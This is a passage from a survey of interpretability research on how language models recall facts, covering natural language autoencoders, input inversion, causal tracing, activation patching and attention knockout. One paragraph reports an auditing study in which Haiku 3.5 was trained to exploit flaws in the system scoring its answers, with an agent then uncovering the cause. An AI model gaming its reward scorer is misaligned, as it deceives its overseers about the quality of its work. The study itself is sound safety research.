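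Longer questions don't always follow this order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the same Patchscopes setup to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B with questions of up to four steps. On four-step questions, Llama 3's final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first middle entity became readable at the subject (layer 5.6). This reversal remained after they filtered out noisy outputs, but they didn't find it for two-step questions. They attribute it to early layers recalling many related facts at once and later attention layers selecting among them. A likely answer, such as a large country in a question about countries, might also become readable early without much recall.

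Models with 8 billion parameters may often fail to take both steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of this size, trained on a trillion tokens, on questions with three possible answers, where the prompt supplied all the facts. The models were right about 50 percent of the time at best when they had to answer directly, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when background text came with the question.

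### Natural language autoencoders

Patchscopes depends on whatever ability a model already has to interpret a state placed in its prompt. Researchers can also train that ability, using questions about states whose answers they know. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activation oracles, which are trained this way on questions such as what a hidden instruction contains. Researchers can't use this method to train a model to describe everything in a state, because nobody has a correct description of that kind to train on.

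Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided the need for one. At Anthropic, they trained two copies of a model together. The first, the verbalizer, receives a state in place of a token embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the state. Training minimizes the average of

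‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the original state, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: it writes several descriptions of the same state, and training favors those that lead to smaller errors.

The usual score, the fraction of variance explained, is the same measure as R² for linear probes. The verbalizer wrote nonsense at first, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began by training both copies on summaries of the preceding text written by Claude Opus 4.5. That gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and the joint training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A high score means that the description distinguishes the state from others, but not necessarily that it explains the state. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this its main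 criticism.

With training, the descriptions improved on five tests where the researchers knew what a state should contain, such as a user's occupation that was evident from the conversation. Some gains were small, such as Opus 4.6's rise from 83 to 86 percent on a classification test. A model that just read the whole text would probably do well on all five, so the tests are better for comparing autoencoders than for showing that a description reveals something new.

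Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. They paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

To test whether a description relates to what the model does, the researchers edited it. Opus 4.6 had read the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the description of its state at the line break mentioned "rabbit" as a rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, rebuilt states from both versions and added the difference to the model's state. In about half the attempts, the model ended the next line with "mouse" or a word that rhymes with it. This edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely, but in another experiment the edit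 contained no word of the answer. The researchers changed a description to say that even numbers were penalized instead of rewarded, and Opus 4.6 more often gave the odd number that the user had asked for.

The descriptions are least reliable on particular entities. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. Claims about the theme of a text were right more often than claims about names and details, and most false claims were related to the text. Claims that recurred at several neighboring tokens were more often true. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026)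 advises reading the descriptions for themes and confirming them by other methods.

### Recovering the input text

A state can preserve the input text exactly without organizing its meaning in any useful way. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts almost surely give different final states at the last token of a decoder-only model. For two prompts s and s′, they considered the squared distance between the states r, as a function of the model's weights θ:

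‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

Under their assumptions, this function is smooth enough that it is zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with probability zero. They rule out the first case by showing that some choice of weights always separates the two prompts. They also prove that ordinary training doesn't move a model into the probability-zero set.

Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the text one token at a time from the states at every position. It runs candidate first tokens through the model until one reproduces the first state, keeps that token, and repeats the search for each later token. This works because the causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier states. The last state alone is in principle enough to recover the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

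Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a related search on GPT-2's last layer. With the largest search budget, it recovered 97.5 percent of ten-token prompts exactly. The search recovered content words almost perfectly. Most errors in their experiments were on common function words, which have many close neighbors among the token embeddings.

None of this requires the model to have learned anything. The theorem also holds for a network with random weights, which has no information about where the Space Needle is. SIPIT could recover "The Space Needle" from such a network's states, and a reader who knew Seattle could supply the location. In theory, a state at the end of a name determines the whole prompt, yet the models in the Entity Lens experiments failed to write more than a third of the names from it. Distinct inputs can produce states with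 small differences that a search can detect but the model does not use.

### Knowledge from the describing model

A model's description of a state can look right but be wrong about what the state contains, for two reasons. The model may reconstruct the input text and answer from that, a failure that Barez and colleagues warn of and *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls text inversion. It may also recognize an entity and add facts from its own training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their verbalizer could infer things the state doesn't contain. They point out that it can't copy a text longer than its description. However, a few recovered words are enough to identify Diana.

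When the describing model is more capable, it is harder to rule out that a description comes from that model's own knowledge rather than from the state. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues moved states from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B, the descriptions generally improved. The larger model may have read the states better, or it may just have known more about the subjects. The questions put to a describing model can also suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording the questions they put to their activation oracles changed scores by as much as 10 percent.

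The problem also affects one of the more impressive results for natural language autoencoders. Anthropic trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and included documents about an invented Oxford study of those flaws. An AI agent investigating the model found the root cause in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with an autoencoder, and in less than 3 percent with other interpretability tools. Some descriptions mentioned the Oxford study, which was absent from the autoencoder's training texts. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the verbalizer from a copy of the altered model, which had already been trained on the documents about the study, so the mentions could have come from the verbalizer's own weights.

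Several controls address parts of the problem. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares each reconstruction with mismatched states to measure the score a description would get by fitting states in general. It also uses a separately trained second reconstructor to catch descriptions that only the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer can interpret, and it judges each claim in a description individually. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) ranks a fixed list of candidate phrases against a state, then swaps in another state to check that the ranking changes. An unchanged ranking would reflect the candidates rather than the state. To check for text inversion, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) asks Qwen3-8B about properties such as the native language of an essay's writer. It asks for each property in 32 phrasings, once with the essay and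 once with descriptions of its states, to see whether the descriptions reveal more than the model reports from the text.

The most direct control is to use a describing model that was not trained on the answer. Researchers have fine-tuned models to give hints about a secret word without saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* applies a verbalizer trained on the original model to these altered copies. The verbalizer was never trained on the secret words, and the user's message is the same for copies with different words, so a secret word in its description can't come from the text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used the verbalizer to describe the difference between an altered model's states and the original's, and recovered the secret word for most of the models. In those cases the word must have reached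 the description through the states. A secret word is an unusually favorable target, though, because the fine-tuning makes it relevant to every reply. The equivalent test for the Space Needle would need a describing model that was never trained on the tower's location.

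## Corrupting, restoring and swapping hidden states

When a language model describes a hidden state, it may add facts from its own weights. Activation patching doesn't rely on such descriptions. A researcher replaces one hidden state in an ordinary run with a state from another run and checks whether the model's answer changes. Li, Nye and Andreas used such a swap to make T5 treat two beakers as empty. In decoder-only models, researchers have used patching mainly to study at which token and in which layers a model recalls a fact. The results depend partly on how they corrupt the run before restoring hidden states.

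### Three runs of one prompt

Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing, a version of activation patching that later studies of factual recall have often adapted. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

- In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researcher saves every hidden state.
- In the corrupted run, she adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The model can still tell that the prompt asks for a place, but it has lost much of the information about which thing to locate, so "Seattle" becomes less likely.
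- In the restored run, she adds the noise again but overwrites one hidden state, say at "le" in layer 15, with the saved clean one. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

Two differences summarize the outcome, where P is the probability of the right answer in each run:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Suppose the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 90 to 10 percent, and restoring the state at "le" raises it to 50 percent. The total effect is 80 percentage points and the indirect effect of that state is 40, so restoring a single vector recovers half of the lost probability.

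A large indirect effect means that the restored state contains information about the subject that helps the rest of the model produce the answer. That information could be the tower's location or only its identity.

### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues sampled 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and repeated the corruption ten times for each fact, with different noise each time. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the correct token from about 27 to 8.5 percent, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

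Restoring a single state helped most at the final token in the last layers, which is unsurprising, and at the last subject token in the middle layers. At the last subject token, the average indirect effect peaked at 8.7 points in layer 15, nearly half of the total effect. This average understates the effect that restoring one state can have, because the best layer varies from fact to fact. When Meng and colleagues took the most effective layer for each fact, restoring the state at the last subject token raised the probability to 19.5 percent on average, 11 points above the corrupted run.

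They then restored the outputs of the feed-forward layers and the attention heads separately. Restoring the output of any one layer had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighboring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for feed-forward layers and only 1.6 for attention. At the final token, attention mattered more, with the strongest effect around layer 32.

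Some prompts depart from these averages. To name the maker of Windows Media Player, GPT-2 XL relied mainly on the state at "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it relied on "Mitsubishi" rather than "Electric". In both cases the early words identify the company. For Madame de Montesson's place of death, it relied mainly on "Madame", so the answer looks more like a guess from a French title than recall of a fact about her.

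### What the feed-forward layers contribute

A clean state restored at "le" in a low layer still passes through the feed-forward layers above it. To test whether those layers matter, Meng and colleagues restored the clean state but fixed the feed-forward outputs at that position to their corrupted values. If the restored state already contained all the information needed at the final token, this would barely change the effect of the restoration.

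The restored states lost their effect in the lowest layers but kept most of it in higher layers. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values did not produce this difference. A clean state from a low layer therefore helps only if the feed-forward layers can process it, while a state from a higher layer has already gone through the necessary processing.

From this, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that when the model recalls a fact, the middle feed-forward layers receive a state that identifies the subject and add properties of that subject from memory, and attention in higher layers then copies the accumulated result to the final token. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could store any fact, and they tested this by editing the weights of a single layer.

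The severing test only partly supports the first half of the hypothesis. It shows that the feed-forward layers do something necessary at the end of the name, but they might be identifying what the name refers to rather than adding "Seattle" to the state.

### Noise, measure and number of layers

No real text produces the noisy embeddings of the corrupted run, so the model may behave in ways it otherwise never would. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared noise with a more natural corruption that replaces the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. They built 145 pairs of prompts from the facts of Meng and colleagues and restored feed-forward outputs at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with swapped subjects.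 The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together.

In a different task, Zhang and Nanda found signs that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanism. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", certain attention heads in GPT-2 small attend to the name to be copied, with an average weight of 0.58 on "Mary". Swapping the second "John" for "Mary" correctly shifted their attention to "John". Adding noise to the second "John" split their attention between the two names, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". Restoring the heads that normally direct this attention fully recovered the model's preference for "Mary" after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

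That evidence is tentative, and Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the noise results are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave the sharper peak. Noise and swapping also remove different information. Noise can hide that the subject is a European landmark, while swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum removes only what distinguishes them. Part of the larger peak under noise may therefore come from restoring the subject's general category. If so, swapping is the better test of whether a state identifies a particular thing.

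The choice of measure matters as well. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing probability with the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the right answer and for an alternative:

logit difference = score(Paris) − score(Rome) = log P(Paris) − log P(Rome)

Measuring effects by probability exaggerates the differences between strong and weak ones when the right answer starts out unlikely. Suppose that, after corruption, the odds of Paris against Rome are 1 to 1,000 and every other answer has zero probability. Restoring one state multiplies the odds by 10, and restoring another multiplies them by 100. The probability of Paris rises by about 0.9 points in the first case and 9 in the second, a tenfold difference. Measured by logit difference, the second effect is only twice the first.

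This affects the claim that the last subject token is special. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects over all layers and compared the last subject token with the middle ones. With swapped subjects, the last token's total was 4.33 times as large when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect by logit difference.

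Restoring three, five or ten feed-forward layers at once also produced a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of their separate effects when, as in the original experiments, the corruption was noise and the measure was probability. The layers may do something together that none does alone, or a run of clean layers may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them. In either case, the 6.6 points that Meng and colleagues report are the effect of restoring ten layers together and can't be assigned to any one of them.

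To test the robustness of their results, Meng and colleagues also corrupted the token after the subject, drew noise that matched the mean and spread of real embeddings, and tried uniform noise. The early site remained, but the effects were smaller. All of these checks use noise, so they don't address the objection that noise puts the model in an unnatural state. Some newer work has adopted the other measure, logit difference. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) scores each prompt this way, for example by the difference between the logits for "Virginia" and "Milan" as the location of Virginia State Route 33.

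### The same site in other models

Meng and colleagues found similar patterns in GPT-J and in GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters. In both, the states at the last subject token had strong effects and the feed-forward layers played a large part. Attention in the first layers at that token was more important than in GPT-2 XL. The two models have fewer layers (28 and 44, against 48 in GPT-2 XL), and Meng and colleagues suggest that they therefore have to gather the tokens of a name within one or two layers.

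The site also appears in Mamba, which predicts the next token as GPT does but is not a transformer and has no attention. Mamba carries information forward in a running summary of the text, and each of its layers is a single block with no separate feed-forward part. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) traced 400 facts in Mamba-2.8b, using swapped subjects as Zhang and Nanda advise. For example, to study "Michael Jordan professionally played", they put hidden states from the run on that prompt into a run about Pelé.

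Restoring a state at the last subject token had a strong effect in the early and middle layers. Restoring one at the final token had almost no effect up to about layer 46, but recovered the answer completely after that. The effect at the early site therefore doesn't depend on noise, at least for whole hidden states. In Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size as Mamba, feed-forward layers work only at the early site. Sen Sharma and colleagues found no component of Mamba that did the same. A model can apparently gather the information it needs at the end of a name without a separate component for it.

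Alibaba's Qwen models fit the original account less well. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced 100 facts in each of 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In most GPT and Llama models, feed-forward layers had the largest effect at the early site. In Qwen models, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect, and in Qwen 2.5 1.5B it was larger than that of the feed-forward layers. The DeepSeek models in the study started from Qwen or Llama and mostly behaved like the model they came from.

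Choe and colleagues ran a severing test whose results seemed to contradict this. They restored the clean state but kept the most important attention or feed-forward layers corrupted. The table shows how much of the indirect effect disappeared.

| Model | Attention severed | Feed-forward severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
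| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

Choe and colleagues argue that information can bypass a blocked attention layer, so the test does not reveal attention's role. They set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were plausible facts about the subject. Zeroing early attention greatly reduced the count in most Qwen models and in Llama 3.2 3B.

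Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen stores many of its facts in early attention layers, but their tests don't establish this. Severing the feed-forward layers removed over 80 percent of the effect in Qwen too, so its early attention may prepare a state that the feed-forward layers need. This preparation can't consist only of joining the pieces of a name, because the pattern persisted for 100 single-token subjects. They also compared feed-forward width, the number and type of attention heads, and vocabulary size, but none of these explained the difference.

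Park and Jo (2026) report a milder version of it in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. In Qwen 2.5 7B, early attention made a secondary contribution, but feed-forward layers still dominated the early site, as they did in Llama 3 8B. Park and Jo mainly studied masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens over several steps and, like BERT, have no causal mask. They traced two of these, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, and found the early site at the last subject token in both.

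Dream could have inherited the site from Qwen 2.5, whose weights it started from, but LLaDA was trained from scratch. In LLaDA, every token of a name can draw on the whole name, yet the last one matters most. The causal mask therefore can't be the only reason that models gather information there. The diffusion models' peaks were weaker and more spread out than the decoders', even for facts that both kinds of model predicted with similar confidence.

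### Changing one attribute of a city

Restoring a whole state doesn't reveal what information it contains. If the state at the end of "Paris" holds the city's country, language and continent, a researcher should be able to change one without changing the others. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests this with cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of the 3,552 cities has six attributes: country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone and continent.

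To change only the continent, the researcher runs "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces part of the state at the last token of "Paris" with the same part of a state for Tokyo. Several of the methods in the test choose that part by finding a set of directions, which form the columns of a matrix Q. The swap is then

h ← h + QQᵀ(h′ − h)

where h is the state for Paris and h′ the state for Tokyo. The columns of Q have length one and are at right angles to each other, so QQᵀ picks out the part of the difference that lies along them. With as many directions as the state has dimensions, the formula replaces the whole state.

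A successful swap makes the model answer "Asia". The Cause score is the share of prompts on which the answer changes as intended. After the same swap, the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The Iso score is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer does not change. The overall score is the average of the two.

Huang and colleagues tested eight methods on Llama 2 7B and took the best layer for each. On cities and other entities left out of training, replacing the whole state scored 40.5 percent and a sparse autoencoder scored 48.6 percent. The best method, which trained Q directly for both goals, scored 60.1 percent, or 65.6 percent when the entities were familiar and the prompts were new. The comparison doesn't include a baseline swap that changes nothing. Such a swap would score close to 0 on Cause and 100 on Iso, averaging about 50,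 so the autoencoder did no better than leaving the model alone. The best method did separate attributes to some extent, using directions that span only about 4 percent of the state.

Its success also depended on the layer. In early layers, the directions it found for a city's country didn't work on new cities. By layer 8, the swap changed the country fairly reliably but also disturbed other attributes about half the time. By layer 16, the Iso score had risen from 0.5 to 0.8. The attributes become easier to separate in layers where the model is still processing the name, which fits the idea that middle layers add distinct properties to it.

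All five supervised methods had trouble changing a city's country without also changing its language, or its latitude without its longitude, but they separated language from continent more easily. The hidden state could still store country and language separately. If later layers derive a city's language partly from its country, then changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its language to Japanese, and the test would count that as a failure.

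### When the final token takes up the relation and the entity

The state at a name can hold many attributes, but the model has to answer with one. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) examined in which layers information about the relation and the entity reaches the final token. The experiments used Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Phi-2, with eight families of short prompts. Two were about countries, "The capital of France is" and "The official language of France is". In the other six, the answer was a past tense, present participle, plural, opposite, comparative or chemical symbol, so "entity" here includes words such as "walk" and "cat".

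To test the relation, Agarwal ran the prompt about France's capital and replaced the state at the final token with the state from the prompt about France's language. The relation had transferred if the model then output "French". To test the entity, Agarwal used the state from the prompt about Japan's capital instead, and the swap succeeded if the model output "Tokyo". Agarwal tested every other layer and defined the onset as the first tested layer where a swap worked more than 40 percent of the time both there and at the next tested layer.

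| Model | Layers | Onset of relation | Onset of entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

The relation took effect 10 to 16 layers before the entity. The order was the same with thresholds from 20 to 50 percent, but at 50 percent the gap shrank to between 4 and 10 layers, because the relation's onset moved later while the entity's hardly moved.

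A model could pass the relation test if the replacement state contained the word "French", so Agarwal also took the replacement from the prompt about Japan's language. Copying the answer would then produce "Japanese", while applying the relation to the original country would still produce "French". At the layer where this worked best in each model, the output was the answer for the original subject in 79 to 86 percent of cases and the copied answer in at most 11 percent. At those layers, the final token's state seems to hold something like "name the language", which the model then applies to France.

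In later layers, swapping in a state made the model give the answer from the prompt that state was copied from. This is weaker evidence about the entity than it seems, because late states from unrelated prompts also overwrote the answer more than 90 percent of the time. In these layers, the final state mostly encodes the word the model is about to produce. As a further check, Agarwal added directions for relations or entities to the states instead of swapping them. In middle layers, relation directions produced the intended answer 62 to 77 percent of the time, and entity directions did so 1 to 25 percent of the time. In late layers, entity directions did so 43 to 95 percent of the time.

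To rule out that the entity takes effect late because the model hasn't identified it yet, Agarwal took 83 pairs of prompts with the same relation but different entities and compared swapping states at the entity's own token with swapping them at the final token. In early and middle layers, swapping at the entity's token (replacing the state at "France" with the one at "Japan", for example) changed the answer 90 to 100 percent of the time. Swapping at the final token changed it about 2.4 percent of the time, or in two of the 83 pairs. In late layers the pattern reversed, with swaps succeeding 88 to 97 percent of the time at the final token and 2 to 4 percent at the entity's token. The reversal came at or just after the entity's onset in every model.

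Swapping the state at the entity's token is almost guaranteed to succeed in the lowest layers, because replacing the state at "France" with the state at "Japan" there amounts to changing the word in the prompt. This success shows that the token's identity is available there, not that the model has already recalled Tokyo. The failure in later layers is more informative. Once replacing the state at "France" no longer changes the answer, the information needed from that state must already have reached the final token. Agarwal's description of this as delayed routing, rather than delayed knowledge, fits the identity of the country but does not establish where the model looks up the capital.

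Word order complicates the comparison with causal tracing. All eight templates name the relation before the entity, so the state at "France" can already reflect that the prompt asks for a capital. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the name comes first, so the states at the name can't reflect the question. Agarwal's models also had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the prompts were simple fill-in-the-blank sentences, with 12 to 33 items per family. These experiments didn't test whether the relation still comes first in longer texts or when the question follows the name.

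## Evidence from attention

Swapping hidden states shows roughly when information about a subject reaches the final token, but not which attention heads carry it there. Researchers have studied this transfer by blocking it, reading what individual heads add to the final token, and changing what they add.

### What one head adds

If a head at "downtown" has a weight of 0.8 on "le", it is tempting to conclude that the head is collecting information about the tower. But the weight is only one part of what the head adds at position t:

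c(t) = W_O · Σ α(t, j) · v(j), summed over positions j up to t

Here α(t, j) is the attention weight on position j, v(j) is the value vector that the head computes from the state at j, and W_O is the head's part of the layer's output matrix. Suppose the head has a weight of 0.8 on "The" and 0.2 on "le", and the value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 2 after multiplication by W_O. The contributions have lengths of 0.08 and 0.4, so the contribution from "le" is five times as long as the one from "The", although "le" has a quarter of the weight.

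Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured these lengths in BERT-base. At the separator token, large weights tended to go with short vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the token contributed little. This would explain why Clark and colleagues found that changing the attention to separators barely altered BERT's output. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although word frequency barely correlated with the weights.

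Even a long vector may not affect the answer. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) therefore treats maps of attention weights as a source of hypotheses that researchers must test with interventions such as removing heads.

### Blocking attention to the subject

Geva and colleagues developed attention knockout, which blocks attention between two chosen positions in every head of the chosen layers, like an extra causal mask. They tested it on about 1,200 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and about as many that GPT-J does. They blocked the final token's attention to different parts of the prompt, nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

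Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The final token therefore seems to receive the relation before the subject, the order Agarwal later found by swapping states. Unlike Agarwal, Geva and colleagues also used prompts that began with the subject, and information about the subject arrived in the same range of layers whether or not the subject came first.

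To test which of the subject's tokens matters, they also blocked attention to all but one of them in GPT-2 XL. The prediction usually survived when the remaining token was the last one, but when it was an earlier one, the answer's probability typically fell by 50 to 100 percent. This is more direct evidence for the role of the last subject token than the causal mask provides.

The 60 percent figure needs correcting because blocking attention to the first token of a prompt does a lot of damage whatever that token is, and the subject comes first in many of these prompts. When Geva and colleagues left the first position unblocked, the largest loss from blocking the subject fell to 40 percent. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the loss from blocking the relation fell from about 20 percent to less than 5. The two peaks remained, in the same order. The 40 percent figure seems the fairer estimate, although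 this method leaves the whole name unblocked when a prompt opens with a one-token name.

Information can also reach the final token indirectly. Even if the direct connection from "Space Needle" is blocked, the token "is" can take in information from it in an early layer and pass that information to the final token in a later one. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this leakage, which is one reason they block several layers at once. Knockout identifies direct connections that the model needs, but it doesn't measure all the information that travels from the subject to the answer.

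### What the last subject token contains

To find out what information could be reaching the final token, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the subject's state and measured the attributes rate, which is the share of the lens's top 50 tokens that appear in a set of candidate tokens for that subject. They built each set from Wikipedia paragraphs that mention the subject, removing common words and short fragments, which left a little over 1,000 candidates per subject.

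At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent. In the middle and upper layers, it was far higher at this token than at the first subject token, the token after the subject or the final token. For Iron Man, the top tokens in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, they included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The measure counts any word that appears near the name on Wikipedia, so it detects associations as well as facts.

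Most of these words were not readable from the name's tokens alone. The average of the tokens' embeddings gave a rate of 4 percent in GPT-2 XL and 12 percent in GPT-J. To see which components add the rest, Geva and colleagues set the outputs of ten consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token. Removing early feed-forward outputs cut the rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL by about 88 percent, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30 percent. Zeroing ten layers is a drastic change, so the exact size of each drop may not mean much, but the difference between the two components is large. This result agrees with the severing test in causal tracing, except that it gives the lowest feed-forward layers a bigger role.

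Geva and colleagues note that the rate could in principle rise because the states become easier for the logit lens to read. They doubt this explains the whole trend, since the rate also increased in the last few layers, where the logit lens approximation is better.

### Where the answer appears

The model still has to produce one answer from a state that carries many associations. Geva and colleagues multiplied each attention layer's output at the final token by the output matrix and checked whether the top-scoring token was the model's final answer. They call a match an extraction, and they ran the same test on the feed-forward layers. The table shows the percentage of prompts with an extraction in at least one layer.

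| Component and condition | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, nothing blocked | 68.2 | 76.7 |
| Attention, subject tokens blocked | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Attention, all other tokens blocked | 31.5 | 45.6 |
| Attention, only the last subject token and final token visible | 44.4 | 34.8 |
| Feed-forward, nothing blocked | 31.3 | 41.0 |

Attention was the more frequent source in both models, and it needed both the subject and the rest of the prompt. When attention extracted the answer, the answer's average rank in the subject's state was about 1,000, out of a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens, so the heads weren't just copying the most prominent word from that state. Even with an attributes rate of 50%, meaning that half of the top 50 tokens are related to the subject, the required fact may not be among them.

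Extraction also depended on the model's processing at the subject's tokens. When Geva and colleagues fed later attention layers the subject's states from an early layer, the extraction rate in GPT-2 XL fell by up to half. Using early states from the other tokens lowered the rate less.

Attention heads may store some of the facts. Researchers can combine a head's value and output matrices with the token embeddings to build a table of the words the head would promote if it attended to a given token. For 30.2 percent of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, at least one head's table listed the answer among the top ten words for one of the subject's tokens. For example, one head paired "iPod" with "Apple". In GPT-2 XL, such pairs were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the model.

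Geva and colleagues conclude that attention weights store factual associations too, contrary to the common view that only feed-forward layers do. However, some of the pairs in their tables match "van" with "Dutch" and "Sven" with "Swedish", "Norwegian" and "Danish". Pairs like these could help a model guess facts from names, a concern raised in *E-BERT*. The tables are also approximate because they are based on token embeddings, while in a real run the heads receive processed states.

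Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, attribute more of factual recall to the feed-forward layers. They asked GPT-2 small for the capitals of 15 countries in 15 phrasings. Two heads, in layers 9 and 10, mostly moved the country's name to the final token, where "France" became readable before "Paris". The feed-forward layer in layer 10 then shifted the state from the country toward the capital.

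When that layer's output was read by itself through the output matrix, neither the country nor the capital had a noticeable probability. Lv and colleagues found the layer's effect only by using a regression to separate what it adds from what it repeats of the heads' outputs. Within the plane defined by the two words' output vectors, the added part pointed from the country to the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.95. The extraction test would miss a contribution like this, so the 31.3 percent for feed-forward layers could be too low. However, the layer 9 head could also turn some countries into their capitals by itself, so the two accounts overlap.

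### Recall as a sum of partial signals

An extraction requires a single layer to rank the answer first. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) argue that models often reach the answer by adding up signals that would not be enough separately. In an invented example, one group of heads adds 2 points to both "Italy" and "Rome" because the prompt mentions the Colosseum, and another adds 2 points to each of "Italy", "Spain" and "Egypt" because the prompt asks for a country. "Italy" has the highest total, 4 points, although each group gave the same number of points to every word it promoted.

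They studied this mainly in Pythia-2.8b, with 106 handwritten prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". A head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, so they could multiply each term by the output matrix and measure how much of the head's push toward the answer came from the subject and how much from the relation. They found four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads take at least ten times as much from the subject's tokens as from the relation's. They contributed 18 percent of the answer's final score.
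- Relation heads do the reverse and promote many possible answers, such as a range of countries. They contributed 24 percent.
- Mixed heads take a substantial amount from both and contributed 27 percent.
- Feed-forward layers at the final token also promote many answers of the right type. They contributed 30 percent.

These shares leave out several components that pushed against the answer.

Subject heads were often unaffected by the question. One of them promoted "basketball" even on a prompt asking which country Michael Jordan is from. Relation heads seemed not to depend on the subject. When Chughtai and colleagues swapped the outputs of the five strongest relation heads between prompts about different athletes, the model was no less accurate on average at naming their sports.

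They also removed each kind of contribution from the final scores but left its effects on later layers in place. Every removal made the answers less probable, but by different amounts. For the countries of landmarks, removing the subject heads raised the loss (the negative logarithm of the answer's probability) by 250 percent, and removing the relation heads raised it by 710 percent. For athletes' sports, removing the subject heads raised it by only 17 percent.

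This changes Geva and colleagues' account, in which the final token uses the relation to pick one attribute from the subject's state. Chughtai and colleagues did find heads that attended more to the subject when the prompt asked for a country or city, but only a handful, and all of them dealt with attributes of that kind. For many of these simple questions, the model apparently needs little selection, because the relation adds no support for the subject's attributes that would be wrong answers.

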